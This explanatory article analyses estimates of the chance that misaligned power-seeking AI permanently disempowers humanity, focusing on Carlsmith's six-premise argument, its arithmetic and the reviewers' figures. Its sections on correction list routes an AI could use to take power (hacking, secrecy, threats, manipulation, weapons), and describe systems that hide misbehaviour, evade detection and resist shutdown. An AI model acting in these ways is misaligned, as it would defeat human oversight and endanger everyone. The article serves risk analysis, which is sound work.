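# Estimates of the chance that misaligned power-seeking AI would permanently disempower humanity

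## What the estimates measure

Researchers, reviewers and forecasting panels have estimated the chance that misaligned power-seeking AI would permanently disempower humanity, which is a late step in the argument for AI catastrophe. The argument begins with the possibility that people will build AI systems that outperform them at tasks that confer power, and that some of these systems will pursue goals their designers did not intend. Each estimate is the probability that humans would permanently lose control if such systems were in use and trying to gain power.

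Many estimates of AI risk give the broader chance that AI causes a catastrophe at all, which does not show the reasons behind the number. Two people may both put the overall risk at 3 percent, one because she expects engineers to solve the problem of unintended goals, the other because he expects engineers to fail and governments to contain the results. Their disagreement would show if they separately estimated the late step, the chance that misaligned AI that seeks power would permanently disempower humanity. That estimate also requires different knowledge, because the early steps depend mostly on progress in computer science, while the late one depends on how firms, states and other AI systems would respond to an adversary that plans. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway.

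An estimate of this kind is a conditional probability: the chance of one event on the assumption that another has happened. An invented example shows how such figures combine. A town lies beside a river, and the chance of a severe storm this year is 50 percent. If the storm comes, the chance that the levee breaks is 20 percent. If the storm comes and the levee breaks, the chance that water reaches the hospital is 30 percent. The chance of all three events is the product, 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3 percent. In general:

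P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This multiplication rule works even when the events are related, as storms and levee breaks are, provided each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier events have happened. Using the chance of a levee break in a dry year would make the product far too small. The product also covers only one way the hospital could flood. A burst pipe could flood it without a storm, so 3 percent is a lower bound on the chance that the hospital floods.

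In a staged estimate, a forecaster gives each step a probability conditional on the earlier steps, then multiplies the probabilities. Critics suspect that splitting a conclusion into many steps makes it look unlikely (the "multiple-stage fallacy"). The method does at least show which steps the forecaster doubts.

### The six premises

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the argument into six premises. He was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. All six concern what happens by 2070, and each from the second onward assumes that the earlier ones are true. In plain language, with a short label for each:

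1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems, which are AI systems with advanced capability, the ability to plan, and an understanding of what power over humans would bring.
2. Incentives: people have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
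4. High-impact failures: some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause great damage, say over 1 trillion dollars' worth.
5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking grows until roughly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

The first five premises describe events or states of the world, and the sixth is a judgement about how bad the result would be. Multiplying the figure for high-impact failures by the figure for disempowerment gives the chance of disempowerment given only the first three premises.

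Other writers divide the argument differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) uses four claims: sufficiently capable systems will exist, some will develop misaligned goals, some of those will seek power, and this will disempower humanity in a way that amounts to an existential catastrophe. Hadshar's version has no separate stage for a trillion dollars of damage, so a probability for her last claim would not be a probability for Carlsmith's fifth premise.

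### What the terms mean

"APS" stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion. It need not beat humans at everything, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together. Agentic planning means that the system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A program that writes a business plan on request qualifies only if it does so to advance an objective of its own. Strategic awareness means that the model used for planning covers the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. AlphaGo plans its moves in Go but lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the game. Carlsmith deliberately made these conditions easy to meet, and some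 systems that meet them might pose little threat even in large numbers.

In this vocabulary, misaligned behaviour is unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with a system's objectives. If a trading system loses money because it misjudged a share price, it was still pursuing the right goal, so it was not misaligned. Misaligned systems do not always seek power. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that runs an electricity grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity to only one town when its designers wanted it to supply two. People may suffer, but the system does not try to stop anyone from switching it off. It would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to improve its planning, or resisted attempts to remove it from the grid.

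A system is practically misaligned if it would seek power in unintended ways on inputs it meets once deployed. The word "practically" excludes a system that would seek power only in some bizarre situation that never arises. Engineers would have reason to worry about such a system, but it would do no harm of this kind.

Correction could keep misaligned power-seeking from leading to disempowerment. It means that people notice what the system is doing and stop it from gaining or keeping power. This can be as easy as shutting down a system that tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, or as hard as removing one that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. A warning shot is an early, containable case that could prompt a wider response. Most disagreement about the disempowerment step is about how well correction would work.

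To count as disempowerment, a loss of power must affect roughly all humans, so an AI system that took over one company or country would not be enough. A dictator who ruled the world through obedient AI would not count either, because a human would hold the power. The loss must also be unintended. Carlsmith allows that sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be the right path for humanity, if people choose it knowingly. If humans cannot dislodge a misaligned system and settle for keeping part of their power, that falls short of disempowerment, though he doubts that such a settlement would be stable, since the system would still have the motive and opportunity to take more.

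Permanence is probably the hardest part to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a collapsed civilisation's failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible, and the same holds for lost control. A claim of permanence needs some explanation of why every realistic way of regaining control would remain unavailable, so a forecast of permanent disempowerment by 2070 is partly a forecast about the centuries after 2070.

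Humanity could be permanently disempowered without anyone dying. Sienicki and Sienicki treat human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes that may overlap. They note that people could remain numerous and prosperous after losing all meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. Carlsmith considers mass destruction one obvious route to disempowerment, but says a misaligned system could also rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling goods and services that people want.

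Many misaligned systems of similar strength, competing and bargaining among themselves, could disempower humanity as thoroughly as a single dominant system could. Carlsmith compares this to the situation of chimpanzees, who have no say in how the world is run even though no one person or institution rules it.

Carlsmith and Hadshar both use the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, which is an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Whether disempowerment would be one depends partly on what the AI systems would do with the future. Someone who expects them to build a good world, perhaps one full of flourishing nonhuman minds, could accept the fifth premise and reject the sixth. Most people who write on the subject do not expect this, but the possibility is why the two probabilities are kept separate.

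### What each estimate takes for granted

"The chance of disempowerment given misaligned AI" can mean at least three different quantities, depending on how much one assumes has already gone wrong.

| What the estimate assumes | What must still happen |
|---|---|
| Alignment is hard (the first three premises hold) | Someone deploys a practically misaligned system, its power-seeking does great damage, and correction fails for good |
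| Someone has deployed a practically misaligned system | Its power-seeking does great damage, and correction fails for good |
| Misaligned power-seeking has caused over 1 trillion dollars of damage | Correction fails for good |

The alignment difficulty premise in the first row is that one engineering task is much harder than another. It does not imply that anyone has deployed a dangerous system, since developers might see the danger and hold back, or do the harder task anyway. Carlsmith includes the uncertainty about deployment in the high-impact failures step, along with the uncertainty about how much damage would follow.

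The same beliefs can produce different estimates, depending on what the question assumes. For example, a hypothetical forecaster believes that, if alignment is hard, there is an 80 percent chance that someone deploys a practically misaligned system. If someone does, she puts the chance of a trillion dollars of damage at 50 percent, and if that damage occurs, the chance of permanent disempowerment at 25 percent. Her estimate of the chance of permanent disempowerment is 10 percent (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25) if the question assumes only that alignment is hard, 12.5 percent (0.5 × 0.25) if it also assumes that someone deploys such a system, and 25 percent if it assumes the damage as well.

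Carlsmith's own figures move the same way: 40 percent once the damage has occurred, against 20 percent in a shortened version of his argument that assumes only that APS systems are feasible and that alignment is hard. (The 20 percent also includes the judgement that the outcome would be an existential catastrophe, which lowers it slightly.)

A forecaster who expects damage on this scale to frighten governments into action should give a low figure under the third condition. But her figure under the first condition must be lower still if she thinks disempowerment would always involve that much damage. The order of the two figures can change only if AI systems could permanently disempower humanity without ever doing a trillion dollars of recognisable harm. That possibility is a separate branch, and its probability has to be added to the product. The branch looks small under Carlsmith's wording,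 because he offers the trillion dollars as an illustration of "high-impact" power-seeking, and the takeover of all humanity would presumably count as high-impact whatever its cost in dollars. His wording also doesn't require the damage to come as a separate, earlier episode. The branch could matter more for someone who reads the sum as a literal test.

Carlsmith measures the sum in 2021 dollars, adds it up across all the misaligned systems involved, and equates it to about six Hurricane Katrinas. He puts the cost of the Chernobyl nuclear accident at roughly 770 billion dollars and cites an estimate of 16 trillion for the cost of Covid-19 to the United States alone. The third condition therefore describes a very large disaster of a kind that societies have survived before, except that the AI systems that caused it are still planning.

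The estimates also depend on their deadlines. Carlsmith's probabilities are for 2070, and he says that later dates would raise them. The deadline most obviously affects the timelines step, but it can also lower the conditional probabilities. If AI causes a trillion dollars of damage in 2068, humans may still be in control in 2070 and lose it in 2080. An estimate for 2070 leaves out that case, which an estimate with no deadline would count.

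The estimates also cover different outcomes. If the condition and the date are the same, a probability of extinction should be no higher than a probability of disempowerment that includes extinction. "Existential catastrophe from AI" excludes disempowerment that isn't bad for the long-term future, but it may include catastrophes that people cause by using AI as a weapon.

"Loss of control", the phrase that legislators prefer, has the most varied meanings. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares official definitions and finds that they differ even on whether control can be regained. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is irreversible, while the *International AI Safety Report* describes a loss with no clear way to regain control. The playbook's own scale runs from minor deviations to human extinction,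 but it excludes disempowerment because the nature of that outcome is uncertain. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses the phrase much more narrowly, for a state in which a developer's staff can no longer reliably check, reverse or halt AI's changes to the company's own code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. A company might recover from that state, so a high probability of it would be compatible with a very low probability of permanent disempowerment.

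Sienicki and Sienicki state that estimates cannot be directly combined if they differ in condition, time horizon or outcome. Conversion is sometimes possible. If a forecaster gives figures for both the high-impact failures step and the disempowerment step, a reader can multiply them and compare the product with someone else's answer to the combined question. Taking a missing figure from another person is riskier, because the product may then describe a view that nobody holds. Even people who answer the same question may picture different events. Carlsmith concedes that his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market, though he thinks the overall probability of permanent human disempowerment by 2070 is less ambiguous than the steps leading to it.

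## Carlsmith's 40 percent and the reasons for it

In April 2021 Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability and multiplied them:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps to estimate the chance that misaligned power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. The fifth step is disempowerment, to which he assigns 40 percent.

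| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

On these figures, there is a 13.5 percent chance that misaligned systems will have done about a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power by 2070. That total is made up of a 5.4 percent chance that they do this damage and humanity permanently loses control, and an 8.1 percent chance that they do it and humanity still has control. So in 2021 Carlsmith thought people would probably keep control until 2070 even if misaligned systems did that much damage.

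Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises. Someone might deploy a misaligned system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive to do so. A system that falls short of the APS definition might also seek power.

His reasons for the other figures vary in depth. The 65 percent for timelines is his own forecast of AI progress, informed by research at Open Philanthropy, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. He puts incentives at 80 percent because planning and an understanding of the world seem useful for so many tasks. The remaining 20 percent mostly reflects the possibility that collections of specialised programs do the work instead. He was unsure how difficult alignment would be. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances, but thought it might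 be much easier to build one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets. He says he had not thought much about the 95 percent.

Carlsmith explains the 40 percent in three sentences. He says a trillion dollars of damage is very far from the disempowerment of humanity and need not lead to it, especially if AI capabilities rise slowly. But he thinks a world that has suffered that much damage from misaligned, power-seeking AI is already in a dire position, and although it might respond effectively, he is far from certain that it would. He gives fuller reasoning in his chapter on correction but assigns no weights to the considerations there, so the 40 percent is a judgement made with them in mind and can't be recomputed from them.

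### Reasons to expect correction to work

Carlsmith compares a trillion dollars of damage to six Hurricane Katrinas as a reason for a lower figure. The trillion is a total across all misaligned systems, so a hundred incidents costing 10 billion dollars each would reach it even if people had contained every one. To disempower humanity, the systems would then have to defeat or outlast every government and army, and everyone else who wanted to stop them.

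How far a misaligned system gets depends on its abilities and the opposition it meets. Carlsmith expects the opposition to be much stronger than it was in 2021. By the time APS systems exist, people should have better ways to detect and restrain bad behaviour by AI. They should also have AI to help them, including simple tools, narrow systems and agents that behave well in at least some settings. A misaligned system may also face other misaligned systems with different goals, though these might cooperate with it. Its abilities could fall anywhere between slightly better than human and almost unlimited. A system that outperforms the best individual workers may still be weaker than the best human organisations with the best technology.

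Carlsmith lists eleven factors that could help or hinder a system in its search for power, partly to show that wanting power on a large scale is much easier than getting it:

- Capability enhancement: a system that improved its own abilities would gain a great deal, but this may take computing power, data and slow real-world trials as well as skill.
- Secrecy: a system does better if nobody notices it, but governments, banks and computing centres will be monitoring for trouble, and a factory or laboratory is hard to hide.
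- Hacking: breaking into other computers would make it easier to steal money and information or take over machinery, provided the system is better at attack than the defences of its own time are at stopping it.
- Compute: extra computing power would let a system run more copies of itself or train new systems, but other buyers will want the same chips, and the plants that make them cost billions of dollars.
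- Money: a system could steal, invest, sell services or win over rich people, with results that depend on where it starts and whom it competes against.
- Automated infrastructure: factories, drones and power grids that run without staff are easier for an AI system to take over than ones that need human workers.
- Human labour: where a system needs people, it could pay them, make them promises, persuade them or threaten them.
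- Social influence: a system could sway political debate, steer research, lobby, sow mistrust or back particular politicians, companies and dictators.
- New technology: advanced weapons or manufacturing would bring power, but developing them can take laboratories, staff, experiments and time.
- Coordination: copies of one system may share information and act together far better than human groups do, and systems with different goals might even combine against people.
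- Destruction: a system could use or threaten to use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or armed drones, or attack supplies of food, water and energy.

Several of these methods depend on what the world is like when the systems arrive. More automation and computing power would make a takeover easier, and better computer security would make it harder. In open conflict, an AI system could keep backup copies, would be immune to disease, and might have no physical location that people could attack in retaliation. People would have advantages too, since the world's infrastructure is mostly built for human use. A misaligned system might also be unwilling to use some of these methods, because its developers might have trained away any tendency to harm people directly while leaving other kinds of power-seeking in place.

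Carlsmith also expects people to respond to failures. He finds it plausible that deployed systems will steal money, seize infrastructure or manipulate large numbers of people, and that people will contain each incident even as the incidents grow more severe. A serious incident could lead companies to recall products, legislatures to pass laws and states to sign agreements. A frightening enough one could lead to a worldwide ban on some kinds of system, even if such a ban would have seemed out of the question a year earlier. He calls these corrective feedback loops, in which each failure changes the conditions under which people build and use later systems.

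There is some precedent for holding back from a technology. Nuclear accidents led the United States and other countries to use less nuclear power, which Carlsmith thinks plausibly did more harm than good. He says that in 1950 he would have predicted more nuclear weapons, and more use of them, than the world had seen by 2021. People have also held back from human cloning, mainly for ethical reasons. These are his impressions, and he has not studied the cases closely.

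The precedents are better evidence that societies will restrict a technology than that they can restrict one that actively resists. In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a talk from March 2022, Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination spreads and is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or to stop the people cleaning it up. A misaligned APS system would try to do both, possibly with more skill than the people trying to contain it.

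### Reasons to expect correction to fail

The 40 percent assumes that the first four premises are true, which raises it. Under those premises, alignment has turned out to be hard, the incentives to deploy are strong, and misaligned systems have done enormous damage. Carlsmith expected a good number of warning shots before damage on that scale, so people must have failed to respond to them well enough. Someone who trusts the world to learn from its mistakes should therefore take care not to count that trust twice. Much of it belongs in the high-impact failures step, where a good response to early warnings is one of Carlsmith's reasons for going no higher than 65 percent. In the disempowerment step, it should count only toward the chance that a world which has already failed to heed its warnings will react to something much worse.

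#### Why warning shots may not be enough

Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who expected that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people would notice it well before it became catastrophic, and would hopefully not go ahead with systems that kept failing. Carlsmith accepts part of this. Weak systems are easier to correct and worse at predicting when they will be caught, so they are more likely to misbehave in ways that people detect. Researchers may also try to provoke such behaviour in closed environments. If an early system lies to people, breaks out of containment or tampers with its reward signal, that is evidence about the methods that produced it, and the earlier it comes, the more time there is to act. But he thinks relying on these warning shots is overoptimistic, for three reasons.

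More attention to misaligned power-seeking may not solve the problem if it is difficult, and some apparent solutions would only hide it. Suppose developers penalise a system in training whenever they catch it lying. They want it to learn not to lie, but the penalties show which lies they can detect, and the system may learn to avoid only those.

Warnings may also become rarer as systems become more capable, whether or not anyone has made them safer. A more capable system is better at working out what people are looking for and which attempts to gain power they would catch. A quiet period could mean that developers have fixed the problem or that the systems have become more careful not to get caught. Developers might wrongly conclude that the earlier trouble came from a lack of intelligence, which the newer systems have outgrown. Carlsmith adds that there might be hardly any period of open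 misbehaviour even if progress is gradual. Seeing why power is useful may take much the same understanding as seeing why getting caught would be bad for it, so a system could learn the second soon after the first.

Some people may use risky systems despite the warnings, because they think the risk is lower than others do, or because they will accept more of it for profit, power or an advantage over rivals. Carlsmith finds it plausible that at some point nearly all the world's cautious developers will know that certain systems tend to seek power in realistic circumstances, but others will use those systems anyway. That would put pressure on the cautious developers to use them too.

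Carlsmith compares the risk to climate change. The first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896, the subject reached the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and scientists began to agree in the 1980s. More than thirty years later, the problem was still getting worse. He acknowledges that harm from AI could be more immediate, more direct and easier to trace to its cause, which should make a response easier. Those differences matter most in the disempowerment step, which assumes that a trillion dollars of damage has already occurred. The comparison fits the earlier stage better, when the harm is still mostly a forecast.

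#### Speed

"Take-off" usually means the move from one level of AI capability to a much higher and more dangerous one. Carlsmith distinguishes several ideas that people often conflate. A take-off can be fast, discontinuous (much faster than past trends would have suggested), or concentrated (leaving one group or one AI system far ahead of everyone else). It can also involve an intelligence explosion, which is a period of explosive growth driven by AI that helps to improve AI. Recursive self-improvement is the special case in which one system repeatedly improves itself. A take-off could be fast without any of these other features.

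Many earlier writers treated some mixture of these as essential to the danger. Carlsmith assumes none of them and thinks the risk would be serious without them. But he thinks speed would make problems harder to correct, because people would have less time to learn from failures and act on what they learned, and society would be in greater upheaval.

A fast take-off also makes any lead more valuable. Suppose one group is six months ahead of its rivals. If capability, on some scale, doubles every two years, the group's systems are about 19 percent more capable than theirs. If it doubles every two months, the group's systems are eight times as capable. If the group has lost control of its systems, the systems hold that advantage instead of the group.

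Carlsmith calls the likelihood of very rapid escalation a very open question, so his 40 percent has to average over fast and slow cases, though he doesn't give separate estimates for the two. A forecaster could reach the same 40 percent by giving a fast take-off a 30 percent chance and putting the chance of disempowerment at 70 percent if it happens and 27 percent if it doesn't. Someone who shared that forecaster's views about correction but was sure of a slow take-off would put the chance of disempowerment at 27 percent.

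#### Why slow progress might fail too

Even with gradual progress, people might watch the failures get worse and be unable to stop them, particularly if nobody has found an alignment method that keeps working as systems become more capable. Safe systems may also be more expensive or less capable than risky ones, a disadvantage sometimes called an alignment tax. Without strong coordination, people who accept that disadvantage fall behind. They would include those using well-behaved AI to defend against misaligned AI, which weakens the hope that defenders will have good AI on their side.

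Some misaligned systems may stay hidden long after deployment. A system with long-term goals has reason to keep behaving well while an open bid for power is too likely to fail. It could decide to act if other misaligned systems disrupted society badly enough. This matters for the 40 percent because a trillion dollars of damage might be enough disruption to prompt the hidden systems to act. People would then face more opponents while they were busiest with the first ones.

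Humanity could be disempowered without any single system taking control. Carlsmith considers the human position tenuous if nearly all the most capable systems seek power in unintended ways and also drive most scientific and economic growth. An adequate response would probably have to address at least one of the underlying causes: the difficulty of alignment, the strong incentives to deploy, or the large number of people in a position to take the risk. He says it would be unsurprising if that proved hard.

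People might also stop trying to correct a system and agree to share power with it. They might do this because it has made so many copies of itself that removing them all would require shutting down the internet, or because it controls weapons that would make a long conflict ruinous. A settlement that lasted until 2070 would count as avoiding disempowerment by that date. Carlsmith does not analyse these cases in depth, but he doubts that such arrangements would last, so they probably do little to lower his figure.

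### If someone has deployed a misaligned system

None of Carlsmith's premises assumes exactly that someone has deployed a practically misaligned system, so he gives no figure for what would follow. His other numbers do set limits on it. If only the first three premises are true, the chance of disempowerment is the last two steps combined:

0.65 × 0.40 = 0.26, or 26 percent

If the damage has also happened, the chance of permanent disempowerment is 40 percent. Deployment comes between the two conditions, so the chance given deployment is between 26 and 40 percent.

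Where it lies depends on how likely deployment is. Let *d* be the chance that someone deploys a practically misaligned APS system, given the first three premises. Misaligned systems cannot do the damage unless someone has deployed them, so:

P(damage given deployment) = 0.65 / *d*

P(disempowerment given deployment) = 0.40 × 0.65 / *d* = 0.26 / *d*

The value of *d* cannot be lower than 65 percent, or the chance of damage given deployment would be more than 100 percent.

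| Chance of deployment (*d*) | Chance of damage, given deployment | Chance of disempowerment, given deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65% | 26% |
| 90% | 72% | 29% |
| 80% | 81% | 32.5% |
| 65% | 100% | 40% |

Carlsmith does not give a value for *d*, but neither extreme fits his reasons for thinking that high-impact failures might not happen. Deployed systems may have limited abilities or only short-term goals, which would reduce the damage after deployment, and this rules out the bottom row. He also expects warning shots, regulation and self-interest to make developers careful, and some of that care should prevent deployment altogether, which rules out the top row. Around 30 percent is a fair reading of his 2021 view, though he never stated a figure.

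The calculation keeps the 2070 deadline and assumes that the first three premises are true and that the deployment happens. Carlsmith's numbers would not apply if alignment turned out to be fairly easy and one careless company deployed a bad system anyway. The chance of disempowerment would presumably be lower in that case, because many well-behaved systems could help contain the bad one. The calculation also assumes that high-impact failures always precede disempowerment, which is nearly true by definition on Carlsmith's wording.

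It also covers every misaligned system that anyone deploys by 2070, taken together. The chance that a particular system leads to disempowerment could be far lower than 26 percent, especially if there are thousands of such systems.

Multiplying the range by the 95 percent for the final premise gives about 25 to 38 percent for existential catastrophe. The lower end is somewhat above the 20 percent in Carlsmith's shortened argument.

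### How uncertain he was

Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable and subjective, and says that readers should hold them very lightly. To test them, he recalculated the total with low estimates for all the premises and then with high ones. The high estimates gave about 40 percent. The low ones gave about 0.1 percent in his draft of April 2021 but about 1 percent in a later text of the report. A lost decimal point may explain the difference.

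Carlsmith does not list the low and high values he used, but moderate changes to the probabilities of the premises could produce a range this wide. If all six premises were equally likely, a probability of about 61 percent for each would give his total of 5 percent, while 46 percent would give 1 percent and 86 percent would give 40 percent. Someone who is a little too cautious or too confident about every premise can easily be wrong about the total by a factor of five or more.

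Carlsmith also drew a value for each premise at random from a range set for that premise. This gave a somewhat narrower spread of totals, because random draws are rarely low, or high, for every premise at once. He notes that this method misses some correlations. Someone who underestimates how hard alignment is may well underestimate how hard correction is too, so the errors could all be in the same direction, and the wider range may better reflect the uncertainty.

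His central estimate also moved between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. If the other five premises stay at their 2021 values, the disempowerment premise needs a probability of about 8 percent to give a total of 1 percent, and about 78 percent to give a total of 10 percent. The other premises presumably moved too, so his estimate for this one may have varied less. But nothing in the report shows that he was more confident in the 40 percent than in his other figures.

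Carlsmith has two general doubts about all six figures. He suspects that detailed pictures of the future like this one usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussed beforehand, which is a reason to lower the estimate. He also notes that the people he talks to most about AI risk are, like him, heavily selected for being worried about it, which is a reason to trust the estimate less. He tried to allow for both doubts but says he could do so only roughly.

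### The revisions since 2021

In a note added to the report in May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 from about 5 percent to over 10 percent. In the note at the head of the chapter on probabilities, he says that his estimates there have shifted, but he gives a new number only for the total. The figures for the steps are still those of April 2021.

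It is tempting to read the doubled total as a doubled fear of disempowerment, but the arithmetic does not support this. The other five figures multiply to 12.8 percent:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.95 ≈ 0.128

If only the disempowerment step had changed, it would have had to rise from 40 to about 78 percent for the total to reach 10 percent (0.10 / 0.128 ≈ 0.78). Even at 100 percent, the total would be only 12.8 percent. The new total may also include catastrophes that don't fit the premises, for which Carlsmith had wanted to add a percentage point or two. In that case, the disempowerment figure would need to reach only 62 to 70 percent, which is still a very large change.

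The alignment difficulty step also started at 40 percent, so a rise to 78 percent there could account for the whole revision too. The other steps (timelines, incentives, high-impact failures and catastrophe) started so high that raising any one of them to 100 percent would still leave the total below 10 percent.

More likely, several figures changed a little. If the first five all rose by the same proportion, about 14 percent, the total would reach 10 percent and the disempowerment step would be just under 46. But the disempowerment figure may not have changed at all. The total is also just over 10 percent with 85 percent for timelines, 90 for incentives and 55 for alignment difficulty, and the other three unchanged. These combinations are only illustrations, and Carlsmith's new total is not enough to determine which figures changed.

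In March 2023 Carlsmith (2023) announced a version less than half as long, in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. It was to appear in *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection edited by Jacob Barrett, Hilary Greaves and David Thorstad. In its conclusion Carlsmith puts the chance that he lives to see AI permanently disempower humanity at greater than 10 percent. The total in the 2022 note was for something slightly different, existential catastrophe by 2070. He describes the likelihood of the stages in words instead of numbers. He considers it "more likely than not" that powerful AI agents become feasible in his lifetime, and "plausible" that efforts to contain and correct the problem will fail, though "plausible" could mean 40 percent or 70 percent.

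Thorstad (2024), one of the editors, has since criticised part of the reasoning behind the argument. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, he argues that mathematical results about power-seeking do not establish that artificial agents with a wide range of goals would try to disempower humanity. If he is right, the figures for alignment difficulty and high-impact failures may be too high. The criticism affects the disempowerment figure less, because that figure already assumes that systems have sought power and done great damage in the process.

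Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future in double digits. He sets no deadline and gives no figures for the steps. "Double-digit" covers 10 to 99 percent, so this is consistent with what he wrote in 2022 but doesn't show whether his estimate had changed. No later figure is known to have replaced the 40 percent from April 2021.

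The essay does contain some reasons for greater pessimism. Carlsmith had spent much of the previous year writing out the most promising plan he could find for aligning superintelligent systems, which made him more worried. He summarizes the plan as either getting lucky or having AI solve the problem. Getting lucky would mean that people can align and control superintelligent systems without rapid, major advances in scientific understanding. Otherwise, they would have to rely on less capable AI to make those advances quickly, while struggling to check its work and not knowing whether it was undermining them.

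Most of this concerns the difficulty of alignment, but one remark concerns whether people could correct failures. He says that in the science of aligning superintelligence, people cannot learn by trial and error from the failures that matter most. In 2021, much of his hope for correction was that people would contain a series of failures and learn from each one. If the most dangerous failures allow no second attempt, that hope applies mainly to weaker systems, and the chance of disempowerment by superintelligent ones should be higher than his 2021 reasoning suggested.

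## What the invited reviewers of Carlsmith's report estimated

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review Carlsmith's draft and give their own probabilities for his six premises. Twelve of the reviews are public. For the disempowerment premise, which Carlsmith put at 40 percent, the reviewers' estimates range from far below 1 percent to 95 percent.

Most of the reviewers filled in a form from Open Philanthropy, *Alignment report reviewer questions*. For each stage of the argument, Open Philanthropy summarised Carlsmith's reasoning, asked whether the reviewer found it persuasive, and asked for a rough probability that the premise was true, assuming the earlier ones were true. A footnote explained these probabilities in terms of bets. Someone thinks an event is less than 10 percent likely if she would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on a chosen face than win $10,000 if the event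 happens. At the end, the reviewers gave an overall probability of existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith added replies to several of the reviews.

The reviewers were not a random sample. Carlsmith has explained that he and his colleagues approached some people because they expected them to have well-developed disagreements with the report, in either direction. They approached others to learn how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react, and they invited staff at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, to take part. Learning what machine-learning researchers thought was not a priority. An economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to publish it. The range of answers is informative, but because of how the reviewers were chosen, the number of them at each point in the range is weak evidence of how common that view is among experts.

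The reviewers could see Carlsmith's figures when they answered, so their estimates are not independent of his. Aschenbrenner (2021) adopted three of them unchanged in his copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions*, including the 65 percent for high-impact failures. The reviews also come from different times. Aschenbrenner gave his views as of July 2021, while Open Philanthropy added Eli Lifland's review in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023.

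Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, wrote a free-form critique, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. His main figure covers several steps at once, so the table leaves him out. It lists the other eleven reviewers in order of their disempowerment figures. The fourth column is the product of the second and third.

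| Reviewer | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | High-impact failures × disempowerment | Existential catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous 2 | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 1% | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% | 0.00002% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% | 12% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% | 3.5% |
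| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 40% | 9% |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | 71% | 2% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% | 30% |
| Anonymous 1 | 10% | 90% | 9% | 2% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% | 65% |
| *Carlsmith, for comparison* | 65% | 40% | 26% | 5% |

Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace are philosophers. Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland are known for forecasting AI, and Neel Nanda works on AI safety. Anonymous 1 is a software engineer on an AI research team, and Anonymous 2 is an academic computer scientist.

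The median disempowerment figure is 50 percent, above Carlsmith's 40, while the median of the products is 20 percent, below his 26. This can happen because some reviewers who were fairly pessimistic about disempowerment, such as Tarsney and Anonymous 1, thought a trillion dollars of damage was unlikely in the first place.

Soares used Carlsmith's shortened three-step argument and gave 95 percent to the last step, that deployed misaligned systems will disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe. This step combines high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe. He later gave quick estimates for the six-step version, putting both high-impact failures and disempowerment at 95 percent, for a product of 90 percent. Including these estimates would raise the median for disempowerment from 50 to 57 percent and the median product of the two from 20 to 30 percent.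 Adding one pessimistic reviewer changes the medians this much, which is a good reason not to rely on either.

### High figures from people who expect no catastrophe

Anonymous 1 and Wallace both put the overall risk at about 2 percent, less than half of Carlsmith's figure. Both also gave a much higher figure than he did for the disempowerment step. Their probabilities, in the order of the premises, are:

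Anonymous 1: 90% × 50% × 80% × 10% × 90% × 70% ≈ 2%

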